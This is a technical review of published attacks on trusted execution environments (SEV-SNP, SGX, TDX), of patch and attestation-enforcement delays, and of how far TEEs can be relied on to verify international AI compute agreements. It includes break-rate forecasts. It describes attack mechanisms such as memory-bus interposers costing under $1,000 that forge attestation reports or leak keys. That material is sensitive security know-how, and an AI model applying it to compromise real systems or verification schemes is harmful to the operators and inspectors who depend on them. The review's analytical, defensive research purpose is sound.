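AMD's SEV family is the clearest case of a manufacturer closing a whole class of flaws. The first version encrypted a guest's memory but left its registers readable whenever the hypervisor interrupted it. SEV-ES encrypted the registers too, but the hypervisor could still move, replace or remap encrypted pages, and many early attacks depended on this. SEV-SNP added the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records the owner of each memory page and what that owner may do with it. The hardware checks this table before allowing access.

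Eight of the ten breaks of SEV and SEV-ES relied on the hypervisor's control of guest memory or registers, and no break of SEV-SNP did. Researchers now assume the older versions are weak. For example, Schlüter and Shinde did not test Staleus on SEV or SEV-ES because neither guarantees integrity.

Both improvements gave attackers new targets. SEV-ES hid a guest's registers from the hypervisor, so the guest needed another way to pass on the few values that the hypervisor legitimately requires, for instance to imitate a hardware device. AMD added an exception, #VC, for this purpose. *WeSee* (2024) describes how a malicious hypervisor can trigger the exception falsely and make the guest's own code copy data in or out. The researchers used this attack to steal a web server's encryption keys, change firewall rules and gain full control of a guest.

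The RMP became a target because it sits in ordinary memory and must be set up each time the machine starts. *RMPocalypse* exploited incomplete protection of the table on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, all the generations that then supported SEV-SNP. The other route to the table was the interconnect. AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips, and routing rules determine whether a request goes to main memory or to an attached device. Firmware from the motherboard's manufacturer sets some of these rules, because it has the information on which devices are present. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so the security processor is supposed to check the rules it sets.

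Fabricked, by Schlüter and colleagues, showed that the rules for devices take priority over the rules for memory. AMD had locked the memory rules, but malicious firmware could change the device rules and so divert the security processor's writes while the processor was filling in the RMP. This left the table partly blank without any error, and the hypervisor could reach the guests' memory.

The related attacks abuse the same interconnect in different ways. BreakFAST causes the security processor to change protected settings that are off limits to the hypervisor. Staleus makes the security processor work with outdated memory contents while the main cores read newer ones, and it does so without redirecting anything. Both worked every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips the researchers tested.

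Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior all let an attacker switch on debug mode in a guest that forbids it. AMD can fix each of these flaws, but as long as production chips have a debug mode that depends on a setting in memory, any new flaw that lets an attacker change that setting will expose the guest's data.

SEV-SNP also inherited problems it was never designed to solve. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) broke SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees through simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets two programs share one processor core. Cloud providers have a commercial reason to leave SMT on, since it gets more work out of each server.

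### The exchange behind server SGX and TDX

Intel removed a protection when it moved from desktop to server enclaves. Client SGX kept a version number for every block of protected memory and included it in the encryption, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertexts. The processor could also detect when someone replaced a current block with an older one, a property called freshness.

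The version numbers need protection as well, or an attacker could simply restore the old number with the old data. The usual solution is a tree in which each level protects the one below it, and the topmost value never leaves the chip. The cost of such a tree depends on the amount of memory. In a simplified design where one 64-byte block holds eight version numbers, protecting *N* blocks of data requires about log₈ *N* levels and additional storage of

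*N*/8 + *N*/64 + *N*/512 + … ≈ *N*/7 blocks.

Protecting 512 MB would take about eight levels and 73 MB of extra storage. Protecting 1 TB would take about 12 levels and 146 GB, and a single read might require checks at several levels. Real designs can reduce this overhead, but engineers would still have reason to hesitate before applying the method to a large server.

Intel left the integrity tree out of its server chips. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a step back, made to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. TDX uses the same approach, and AMD's SEV-SNP does not guarantee freshness either. In all three, an attacker on the memory bus can recognize repeated contents, because the same data at the same address always encrypt to the same ciphertext. The attacker can also make the processor accept old contents as current, because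 they still decrypt correctly.

An attack on the older design shows what the tree had prevented. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues describe Membuster, an attack that records traffic between processor and memory. Because addresses travel unencrypted, they could see which ones the enclave used and infer secrets from the pattern. Under the coding rules this is an access-pattern leak, the mildest kind of break. Attacks on the memory bus of server chips, by contrast, have extracted attestation keys.

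### Four attacks on the memory bus

Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that exploit this exchange. All four require control of the server's software and an interposer between a memory module and its socket, but none needs a laboratory.

| Attack | Physical access | Equipment cost | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | Interposer that changes addresses, on DDR4 memory | Under €50 | SGX on third-generation Xeon; SEV-SNP | Attacker reads and alters protected data |
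| WireTap (October 2025) | Interposer that only records, on DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | SGX on third-generation Xeon | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Interposer that only records, on DDR5 | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Forged SGX and TDX reports; signing keys from an SEV-SNP guest |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Interposer that discards writes, on DDR5, after one brief visit | $159 in parts | Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Guests work with old data; on TDX, readable guests and forged reports |

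Battering RAM followed BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team. In BadRAM, manipulated memory modules misreported their size, so that two addresses led to the same location and an attacker could reach protected data through the second. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes that check for such duplicate addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM uses an interposer that behaves normally during the check and creates the duplicates afterwards, The Hacker News (2025) reported. KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work, said the device costs less than 50 euros. The researchers believe that a proper defence would require redesigning memory encryption.

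WireTap and TEE.fail build a dictionary of repeated ciphertext and use it to recover a secret key while the processor is using that key. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key by observing a single signing operation on a fully patched machine whose attestation status was "UpToDate".

The same key worked for both SGX and TDX because TDX's attestation also relies on an SGX enclave. TDX was a new design, but it depended on this older component, which ran on the weaker memory encryption.

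Chuang and colleagues then tried the forged reports on working services. They could extract configuration secrets from BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, and profit undetected from advance knowledge of its transactions. They also passed Nvidia's confidential-computing checks with a report from a different computer. Secret Network was also broken again. In 2022 the attackers had reached its shared secret through leftover data in a Rocket Lake chip, and this time they recovered a key that led to it by watching the memory bus. Three years of processor repairs had closed the first route but did not affect the second.

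DDR5 memory's redesigned command system made Battering RAM's duplicate addresses impractical, although security was not the redesign's main purpose. Eleven months later, De Meulemeester and colleagues published DDRop, an interposer that misuses the memory's error handling instead. The memory module silently discards a write, and the processor carries on as if the new data were in place. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and worked only if the attacker slowed the memory down, which a careful operator might notice. DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

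Its effect is most serious on TDX, the newest of the three targets. When TDX sets up the tables that map a guest's memory, it first fills them with blank entries. If those writes are lost, old contents chosen by the attacker remain, and a guest the attacker controls can reach memory belonging to others. The researchers used this to turn on debug mode in a victim's virtual machine, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. They then restored the original data, so the victim's attestation status never changed. They also made a malicious virtual machine present the measurement of a legitimate one.

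TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks. It would stop the attack on other customers' virtual machines, but attackers could still forge the report of a machine they had launched themselves. That matters little to a cloud customer who mainly fears being spied on. For an inspector, who must rely on reports from machines that the inspected party controls, forgery is the worse of the two attacks.

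Costs have fallen along with the barriers. Chuang and colleagues cite about $170,000 for an earlier memory-recording set-up, compared with less than $1,000 for theirs, which they assembled from second-hand equipment with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The old figure was probably an overestimate of what the job required, so the fall is better evidence about attackers' experience than about the chips. The figure for DDRop also covers only parts, priced for a production run of ten, and excludes the labour of designing and assembling the device. But even with a generous allowance for labour, a small group could afford these attacks.

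### Repairs that did not last

Some new breaks are old ones that came back after an incomplete fix. Others only look that way because they affect the same component as an earlier break. The table compares five pairs of breaks.

| Earlier attack | Manufacturer's response | Later attack | Did the response fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Checks for duplicate addresses at start-up | Battering RAM (2025) | Yes, because duplicates can appear after the check |
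| Attacks that read ciphertext through the hypervisor | Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 | TEE.fail (2025) | No for the hypervisor; it never covered the memory bus |
| Single-stepping of SGX enclaves | AEX-Notify | AEX-NStep (2025) | Partly, because counting interrupts still reveals secrets |
| Transient Scheduler Attacks (2025) | AMD's mitigations | Skyfall (2026) | Partly, because they did not cover every case |
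| Fabricked (2026) | Firmware update | Mior (2026) | No, because Mior uses a separate flaw |

**AEX-NStep.** AEX-Notify is an optional Intel feature that makes an enclave run preparatory code each time it resumes after an interruption. It is meant to stop attackers from stepping through the enclave exactly one instruction at a time. Van Schaik and colleagues recommended it to enclave developers in 2023. *AEX-NStep* shows that attackers can still count interrupts and work out which path the program took if they can advance the enclave by roughly one instruction and tell when it has made progress. Its attacks achieved a single step 45% of the time on suitable instructions, and extracted a signing key from an enclave with AEX-Notify switched on.

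Intel had chosen a different defence for TDX, and TDXdown defeated that defence in 2024. The paper suggested that copying the design of AEX-Notify might work better. AEX-NStep weakens that proposal but does not make AEX-Notify worthless, because the attack requires SMT and some versions need many repeated runs with the same secret.

AMD disclosed the Transient Scheduler Attacks in July 2025. They exploit the way the processor guesses where data is in its cache, using a short code calculated from the data's address. The known attacks used the addresses that ordinary programs see. *SKYFALL* found that the processor calculates the same kind of code for physical and internal addresses, so an attacker can reach data that programs cannot normally address.

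The attack also relied on incomplete clean-up. If a hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, the part of the guest's saved state that the processor has already loaded stays in the cache. AMD's mitigations did not cover this case. Besides guest data, the researchers recovered decrypted microcode updates and memory belonging to the processor's most privileged operating mode. The readable microcode may help others search for new flaws.

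*Fabricked* left the RMP blank by diverting the security processor's writes. *Mior* diverts both writes and reads to a device the attacker controls, such as a graphics card. The researchers believe the security processor reads the values back to check them. The device returns what it received, so the check succeeds even though the real RMP in main memory is incomplete. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding on.

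Mior also works on firmware from before the Fabricked fix, so the fix did not cause it and was not meant to stop it. Researchers reported the other interconnect attacks to AMD close together, Fabricked in August 2025 and BreakFAST and Staleus in September, so AMD had three separate reports within about two months. The attacks became public one after another in 2026, which made it look as if AMD kept failing to repair the same fault. All of them still stem from the same decision to let untrusted firmware or software configure the interconnect and to rely on checks afterwards, and fixes for individual flaws do not change that decision.

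Many of these attacks, on both manufacturers' chips, involve SMT. *SGX.Fail* lists switching off Intel's version of SMT as a defence against Foreshadow, the RIDL family, MMIO Stale Data and ÆPIC Leak. AEX-NStep and StackWarp also depend on SMT. A customer who had insisted on machines without SMT since 2018 would have avoided or limited at least six attacks, five of which became public only in 2019 or later. Most other defences discussed here stop only the attack that prompted them.

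### Did the flaws disappear or move?

The evidence that manufacturers close old classes of attack is strongest where they changed the hardware or the architecture. Seven attacks that work on Skylake fail on Rocket Lake. SEV-SNP ended the hypervisor's free control over encrypted pages, and nobody has reopened that class of attack in more than five years. The catalogue contains no new data break of SGX through speculation or leftover data since Downfall in 2023, though researchers have studied SGX less since then.

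A fix by one manufacturer does not protect another's processors. Researchers showed in 2019 that they could sample leftover data inside Intel's processors, and seven years later Skyfall's subtitle describes the same technique "on AMD". Similarly, Intel restricted access to its power readings after PLATYPUS in 2020, but PowerHooK later used power readings to extract encryption keys from AMD's SEV-SNP guests. AMD has responded to PowerHooK and regards it as another way to exploit known weaknesses.

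The argument that newer generations have different flaws, not fewer, rests on where the recent breaks occurred. Each growing class of break follows a change that manufacturers made for good reasons. Protecting whole virtual machines made products easier to use, but it put a complete operating system that responds to interrupts from the host inside the protected area. To enlarge protected memory, manufacturers gave up freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest data written to it. Building processors from several chips improved manufacturing yields, but it added an internal network that firmware must configure at every start.

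The manufacturer's choice of scope has a similar effect. AMD states in its *SNPeek* notice that Zen 5 closes two older sources of leaks, visible ciphertext and performance counters, and that the remaining side channels are out of scope. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD also treats a physical attack as out of scope. Researchers who want a result that will work on the next generation therefore have good reason to look where the manufacturer promises no protection.

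A known flaw seldom survives into a redesigned product, so a newer chip is usually the better choice against an attacker who relies on published methods. Its advantage is less clear against an attacker who can find new flaws. The two newest Intel families did no better than older ones against the attacks of 2022 and 2023, and SEV-SNP has had more breaks per year than the SEV family as a whole.

The loss of freshness is the hardest fact to reconcile with the optimistic reading, because manufacturers gave it up knowingly and no software update can restore it. Future server processors can be judged on two protections. Detecting outdated contents across the whole memory would defeat the method behind Battering RAM and DDRop, and also varying the ciphertext with every write would defeat the method behind WireTap and TEE.fail. Client SGX did both for small memories in 2015, but no server product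 in the catalogue does either.

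## Measuring the time from disclosure to repair

Even when a manufacturer releases a fix on the day a flaw becomes public, people who rely on attestation can remain exposed for months. Their exposure ends only when unpatched machines no longer pass attestation. For Intel's products, this has taken from less than a day to a year after disclosure, depending on the period and on which data the verifier requests. Some of the most serious recent breaks have no fix.

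### Five stages from disclosure to safety

1. Publication: outsiders can read what the attack does.
2. Release: the processor manufacturer issues new microcode or firmware.
3. Delivery: the maker of the motherboard or server builds the fix into an update of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine.
4. Installation: the operator installs the update and restarts the machine.
5. Enforcement: the reference data that verifiers use change, so that unpatched machines count as out of date.

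The BIOS matters because SGX does not trust the operating system. Van Schaik and colleagues explain that on older SGX platforms, the processor derives its keys before the operating system starts, and only for the current security version number or lower ones. The operating system could later load microcode that fixed the flaw, but this could not raise the version number, so the machine still attested as out of date. The usual remedy for that status, according to Intel's support page *Encountered Error* (last reviewed in 2023), is to install the newest BIOS from the machine's manufacturer.

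An honest operator's machines are safe from the fourth stage. A verifier who distrusts the operator remains exposed until the fifth, because the operator can decline to install the patch. Slow patching still affects the verifier indirectly. If *F*(*g*) is the share of honest machines patched *g* days after publication, a verifier who enforces the fix after *g* days is exposed for those *g* days and then turns away a share 1 − *F*(*g*) of honest machines. Enforcing at once removes the exposure but turns away everyone who has not yet patched.

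Some repairs have no fifth stage because, as Intel notes, its attestation data cannot show whether an enclave contains the software protections recommended for certain flaws. A verifier has to check this separately, by accepting only measurements of software versions known to include those protections.

### How long manufacturers took to deliver fixes

*SGX.Fail* includes a study of the third stage. Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The accompanying documentation was unreliable, so they searched the update files for microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, about 5,300 of which were the first to fix one of six serious SGX flaws on a particular product.

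| Measurement | Fastest manufacturer's median | Middle value | Slowest manufacturer's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX fixes, from public disclosure to BIOS update | 25 days (HP) | 52 days | 125 days (Lenovo) |
| All Intel microcode, from its first appearance in any BIOS update | 37 days (HP and MSI) | 61 days | 329 days (Lenovo) |
| All AMD microcode, measured the same way | Just over 70 days (MSI) | 98 days | 1,043 days (Lenovo) |

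At a typical manufacturer, half the products that eventually received an SGX fix still lacked it 52 days after disclosure. Some product lines had the fix before the flaw became public, and others got it many months later. Microsoft was often quicker, releasing Windows updates for three of the six flaws within a week and for the slowest two after 83 days, but those updates could not restore a machine's attestation status. Van Schaik and colleagues cite an earlier study of software in general, in which 78.8% of flaws had a fix by the day of disclosure.

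The study counts only products that received a fix, so its medians understate the true delays. But manufacturers sometimes delete old updates, and if the earliest surviving update is not the first, the delay looks longer than it was. The researchers suspect that their method explains some of Lenovo's extreme figure for AMD. They also had to trust the manufacturers' upload dates.

They also did not measure installation, because they could not read BIOS versions remotely. They suspect that many machines never received the updates, because installing one is a manual job that can damage the motherboard. The medians pool all of a manufacturer's products, so they do not show how quickly data-centre servers received fixes. The six disclosures date from May 2018 to November 2020, so the figures describe the market before TDX and before most of today's server SGX.

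### ÆPIC Leak: 112 days to the first enforcement

ÆPIC Leak, the flaw that exposed enclave memory on Ice Lake and Rocket Lake chips, shows how the fifth stage can lag behind the others. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* is the main source for the dates below.

| Date | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2022 | Researchers disclose ÆPIC Leak | 0 |
| 1 October 2022 | The *SGX.Fail* team confirms that it affects the Secret Network and alerts the developers | 53 |
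| 4 October 2022 | The Secret Network stops registering new machines | 56 |
| 2 November 2022 | Registration reopens for processor types without the flaw | 85 |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel begins enforcement, for some platforms only | 112 |
| January 2023 | Enforcement reaches popular servers and desktops | 145 to 175 |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original date for enforcement | 210 |

Two months after disclosure, affected machines still attested as trusted, even though the attack exposed attestation keys and the attack code was public. Intel moved up its date for fixing this only after van Schaik and colleagues reported their results.

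The Secret Network, the blockchain whose enclaves all share one secret seed, had required new machines to pass attestation through Intel's service, but the service was still approving vulnerable machines. The community also believed that ÆPIC Leak did not affect the network, because the original paper had not demonstrated the attack on the server platform that its documentation required.

The attack had two phases, and only the first was time-sensitive. An attacker first had to register a vulnerable machine, which meant buying an inexpensive PC and following the network's ordinary instructions. Only nodes that proposed new blocks had to deposit at least $35,100. Each registered machine stored an encrypted copy of the seed. Extracting the seed took expertise, but the attacker could do it offline at any later time, even after Intel had begun enforcement. A late patch could therefore block new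 attackers from registering, but it could not stop those who had already registered from extracting the seed.

The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before 4 October were potentially vulnerable. This estimate excludes any attacker who avoided leaving a registration record. The network had used the same seed since it launched private contracts in September 2020, so anyone who extracted the seed could read two years of past transactions. The developers later moved the network to a new seed, which protects only later transactions. Van Schaik and colleagues advise treating all transactions made under the old seed as compromised. Most funds were safe because the network did not rely on SGX to prevent theft.

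### PowerDVD accepted outdated machines

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs. It used SGX to hide the disc-decryption keys from the PC's owner. Intel's service correctly reported unpatched PCs as out of date, but PowerDVD accepted them anyway.

CyberLink never enforced BIOS updates, for commercial reasons. Few PCs supported SGX, and requiring an update just to watch a film would have excluded many of those that did. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation keys from a Skylake PC that still had the Foreshadow flaw, which was more than four years old by late 2022. They then ran CyberLink's enclave outside SGX, and the company's server sent it the decryption keys because the server had no way to distinguish it from an enclave running inside SGX.

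CyberLink's choice shows that a published recovery date is only the earliest date on which a verifier's exposure can end. The actual date depends on what each verifier decides to accept. Pay-per-view films and private contracts call for different levels of caution, and CyberLink may have judged correctly that a stricter rule would cost it more than piracy would.

### Repairs have become faster and default enforcement slower

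Intel has since added ways to bypass the BIOS. For SGX on servers, the operating system can load new microcode, shut down all enclaves, raise the version number and restart the enclaves, which then attest at the new level. Intel can also separately repair the software module that manages TDX. If the host's software does not support these updates on a running machine, restarting the machine is often enough.

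Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the flaws covered by five rounds of TCB recovery from February 2024 to February 2026. By this reference's count, 16 of its 24 entries affect fourth-generation Xeon processors. Ten of the 16 can be repaired without a BIOS update, eight through a new TDX module and two through microcode that the operating system loads. The other six need a new BIOS. Four of the rounds affected these processors, and all but the February 2026 round required a BIOS update, so a verifier who insisted on every fix would usually still have had to wait for the server's manufacturer.

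The new route has also caused confusion. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel acknowledged that data published in May 2025 had wrongly required BIOS updates for one flaw, when microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough.

Intel has lengthened the default delay before enforcement. It said in 2023 that such grace periods are needed because declaring machines out of date at once could cut off many users who had not had a chance to update. The older attestation service had to apply one policy to everyone, but verifiers using the newer system download Intel's signed reference data and can choose between an "early" version, available on the day of disclosure, and a later "standard" version.

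| Recovery | Early data | Standard data | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in August 2023 | Day of disclosure | Six to eight weeks later | 6 to 8 weeks |
| March 2024 | Not compared | Up to six months after disclosure | Up to 6 months |
| August 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 | 12 months |
| February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 12 months |

*Act now* (Beekman, 2025) gives the figure for March 2024 and dates the first 12-month delay to the recovery of November 2024. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing services, but Intel's dates confirm the longer delay. Intel also confirms, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* (Scott_R_Intel), that a verifier who specifies nothing receives the standard data. At the start of December 2026, such a verifier was therefore still accepting machines without the TDX fixes of February. Those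 fixes presumably address some of the vulnerabilities in Google's review of TDX 1.5, which came out the same month.

The one-year default is hard to justify by delivery times alone, since it is seven times the median in the *SGX.Fail* study and almost three times the slowest manufacturer's median. Cloud providers also need time to update their fleets, and Intel's *Platform TCB* describes a status other than "up to date" as relatively common after a recovery. It also states that Intel's own verification service applies new data immediately, and it includes a sample policy that tolerates outdated machines for seven months. The default suits operators who need time to update, but it is a poor choice for a verifier who distrusts them.

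Until April 2025 a verifier could also receive old data without knowing it. Intel signed several versions of this data that were valid at the same time, and according to Beekman, a verifier who relied only on Intel's root certificate could not tell them apart. A provider could therefore have put off security updates for a year without its customers noticing. Intel now publishes a signed list of version numbers, but verifiers have to check their data against it.

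Verifiers should also get the data directly from Intel. Many data centres keep a local copy, and Intel describes delaying the renewal of that copy as the easiest way to create a grace period, typically for up to 30 days. An operator that wanted to hide a problem could delay renewal in the same way.

Verification software can also have faults. Intel acknowledged that, starting with the recovery of late 2024, its library could return an incomplete list of the security advisories for a machine. The overall status remained correct, but a verifier that rejected machines by advisory number might have accepted some it should have rejected. Intel released a fix in late 2025. In August 2026, Intel (2026) issued an advisory for the TDX version of the library, which could return too little detail for a proper security check.

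This section has no comparable enforcement dates for AMD. SEV-SNP customers themselves set the minimum firmware version they accept, so an attentive customer can enforce a fix as soon as AMD releases it.

### Flaws that no update can repair

For some breaks, the time from disclosure to repair has no known end. Intel and AMD consider attacks on the memory bus out of scope and have not scheduled a repair for them.

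Intel did act against one consequence of TEE.fail, an automated service the researchers had set up to produce false attestations with a genuine Intel key. In a forum notice, Intel asked verifiers to refresh their lists of revoked certificates after 9 November 2025, 12 days after it announced the attack. The service's attestations should then fail. Intel also warned that the researchers' sample verification tool would keep accepting them because it used an old copy of the list.

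Intel can revoke a stolen key only if it knows about the theft. These researchers made their theft public, but an attacker could keep quiet and go on using the key. If Intel found out and revoked it, the attacker could extract another from a different machine, because revocation does not fix the flaw.

The key from Intel's Gemini Lake chips is a different kind of permanent problem. According to Intel (2026), a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies posted on 31 March 2026 that he had extracted the "Global Wrapping Key" from a Gemini Lake machine. This key decrypts each device's own SGX key. Secondary accounts describe it less specifically, as a root SGX key.

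Intel learned of the claim from social media on 1 April and responded a week later by extending an advisory from 2022. The revised advisory (Intel, 2022) names the researcher as Mark Ermolov and classifies the flaw as the use of a default cryptographic key in hardware. It rates the flaw as medium severity because an attacker needs physical access, administrator rights and skill in reverse engineering. Intel adds that the researcher worked on machines without the latest fixes or the recommended configuration, and reached the key through flaws known since 2017. Intel (2024) had called earlier findings from this line of research "not surprising".

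These points make the attack less likely against a well-maintained computer that the attacker does not own. They help little when the attacker owns the machine, because the owner decides whether to update and configure it. According to the advisory, Intel will provide no additional mitigations for these products. Only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, have the flaw, and TDX is not affected.

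Intel's attestation service does not appear to have blocked these chips. Intel reported "informational changes" that add a reference to the advisory for the first affected model. A verifier who reads only the overall status might miss that reference, so it would be better to exclude the two chip families by name.

Leaving unrepaired flaws out of the statistics makes repair look quicker than it is. Of the 22 data and attestation breaks since the start of 2024, at least nine have no update that fully repairs them: the eight entries for Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop, and the Gemini Lake key. With about 40% of cases unrepaired, an average repair time is meaningless. A better measure is the share of all breaks, including unrepaired ones, for which enforcement began within 30, 90 or 365 days of disclosure.

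### When the manufacturer stops supporting the chip

A repairable flaw becomes permanent if it appears after support has ended, as Downfall did for Skylake. Intel ends support in two steps. It first stops general security updates, though it may offer more for a fee, and later stops assessing the product for vulnerabilities. According to Intel, from the next recovery round after that, the product can no longer receive a positive attestation result.

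This rule is sensible, because no one can vouch for a chip if its flaws aren't being tracked. But it applies only to verifiers who use the newest data. The standard data is delayed by 12 months, so an unsupported machine could continue to pass for more than a year after Intel stopped examining it. A strict verifier will instead reject every machine of that type on the same date, including those that nobody has attacked.

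SGX as a whole is now approaching this point. Intel dropped it from its 12th-generation desktop and laptop processors but kept it on Xeon servers, as *Intel SGX deprecation review* describes. Software that relied on SGX to play protected discs, such as PowerDVD, could not play them on the new chips.

In October 2026 Intel announced that it would retire SGX from servers too. Diamond Rapids will be the last generation to support it, and existing platforms will have support into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. ServeTheHome's *Intel Xeon 7 Diamond Rapids Now Slated for 2027* reports that the chips are due in 2027 and will lack Hyper-Threading, Intel's version of the multithreading that many earlier attacks exploited.

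Intel's stated reasons for ending SGX concern the market more than the record of breaks. Antipov's *Конец эпохи SGX* (2026) cites the work of adapting each application to SGX, which TDX avoids. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) presents the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had chosen the better approach for cloud providers.

The change makes verification harder, because an outsider can check a small program in an enclave much more closely than a whole virtual machine. Antipov notes that organizations that use SGX to verify particular software components will have to redesign their protection. Intel will presumably also need a new way to sign TDX's attestation reports, because an SGX enclave now signs them.

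Intel plans to provide SGX updates until the early 2030s, so a buyer of a Diamond Rapids server in 2027 can expect roughly three to six years of them. Two flaws in the first SGX chips stayed hidden for seven years or more, so similar flaws in the last generation could come to light after the updates end.

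## Forecasting for hardware that must be trusted for years

If the future resembles the public record, a new server TEE has about an 18% chance of going five years without a public attestation break. The record is so small that the true figure could plausibly be from 1% to 63%.

The TEEs already in data centres, server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, all have memory-bus flaws that no update repairs. On SGX and TDX, these flaws let whoever holds the machine forge its attestation reports. An agreement that relied only on today's processors would therefore start with a known, unrepaired flaw. Forecasting how long hardware will go unbroken is useful mainly for new designs that fix the known flaws.

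### What recent proposals ask of the hardware

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring AI computing, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules on it. One is TEE workload attestation, which a developer could use to prove, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the data. Ansari places it at the third of four levels of readiness, "requires R&D", whereas states could begin physical inspections now.

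In this scheme, TEE attestation best fits domestic regulation and voluntary commitments, and it is not a core mechanism for a multilateral treaty. The core treaty mechanisms include meters that count a chip's operations and switches that disable the chip. They are no more mature than TEE attestation, and they would also have to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

For hardware that a state might attack, Ansari asks for tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find later, rather than tamper-proofing. Ansari argues that this is enough because laboratory attacks, such as editing a chip's circuits with an ion beam, are too slow and expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from a state.

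This argument is weaker against attacks on the memory bus. The parts for DDRop's interposer cost $159. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers, so the parts for one interposer per server would cost about $200,000. Guards who notice people opening servers would be a bigger obstacle than the cost. The attacker may not need to visit every server. TEE.fail passed Nvidia's checks with a report from a different computer, so a verifier who does not tie each report to a registered machine could accept many false reports signed with one stolen key.

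*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The on-chip layer needs secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, and disabling it must leave evidence. The layer also needs a private key that the chip's owner cannot read, which the chip uses to sign records of its work. Confidential computing would help but is not essential.

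Secure boot and attestation can fail in different ways. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, explains that secure boot stores no secret on the device and only has to keep a public key from being overwritten. Attestation does store a secret, and anyone who extracts it can forge reports. A mechanism based on secure boot alone would therefore be immune to key theft, but it could not sign evidence for a remote inspector. Secure boot has also failed in practice, and Baker and colleagues list Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia among the companies affected.

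They doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips will be robust. Without a major effort, they expect on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable design flaws, though they allow that existing ones may prove secure enough. Part of the problem is that chipmakers earn more from performance and early release than from security. Outside testing was also limited. Nvidia had no bug bounty programme, and companies that had one rarely offered more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws.

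*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, instead proposes a system that requires no chip that both sides trust. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving groups of AI servers and send the verifier only hashes of it. The verifier later picks a random sample, and the inspected state must supply the matching data inside a sealed facility on its own territory. Each side repeats the computation under the control of its own small, simple machines, and a result leaves the facility only if the two agree. The only parts both sides need to inspect are simple optical ones, such as the splitters that duplicate a signal.

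The draft cites trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a design to avoid, because their reports depend on a single chain of trust. It also cites nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both rivals could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The security of the draft's own scheme depends on continuous physical monitoring of the site, which a host state may find hard to accept.

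Proposals that do rely on TEEs need them to cover large groups of chips. Ansari calls the lack of multi-GPU support the central limitation of confidential computing on Nvidia's H100, but newer hardware has begun to remove it. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes a mode on Nvidia's Blackwell B300 that protects groups of up to eight GPUs while they share a network with other customers. Frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of chips. The customer also cannot use attestation to verify the shared network's management software, configuration or routing tables. Nobody has published an attack that exploits this, but Fabricked and Mior both worked by changing routing inside AMD's processors.

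### The chance of no break

The simplest forecast assumes a constant rate of first breaks, λ. The chance that a product has no break in *T* years is then

S(*T*) = e^(−λ*T*).

The estimate of λ is the number of first breaks divided by the time each architecture was on sale and unbroken, summed over all the architectures. The four processor designs had their first attestation breaks after 37, 25, 1 and 27 months, or 90 months in total. Nvidia's confidential GPUs and Arm CCA add 40 and 12 months without a break. That brings the total to 142 months, or 11.8 architecture-years, so λ = 4/11.8 = 0.34 a year. Over five years, S = e^(−0.34 × 5), or about 18%.

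The next table repeats the calculation for other kinds of break. Each interval comes from the range of rates reasonably compatible with three or four events.

| First break of this kind | Breaks | Architecture-years | λ per year | No break in five years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any break, including access-pattern leaks | 4 | 6.0 | 0.67 | 4% | Under 1% to 40% |
| Data break | 4 | 8.6 | 0.47 | 10% | Under 1% to 53% |
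| Data break by software alone | 4 | 10.8 | 0.37 | 16% | 1% to 60% |
| Attestation break | 4 | 11.8 | 0.34 | 18% | 1% to 63% |
| Attestation break by software alone | 3 | 17.6 | 0.17 | 43% | 8% to 84% |

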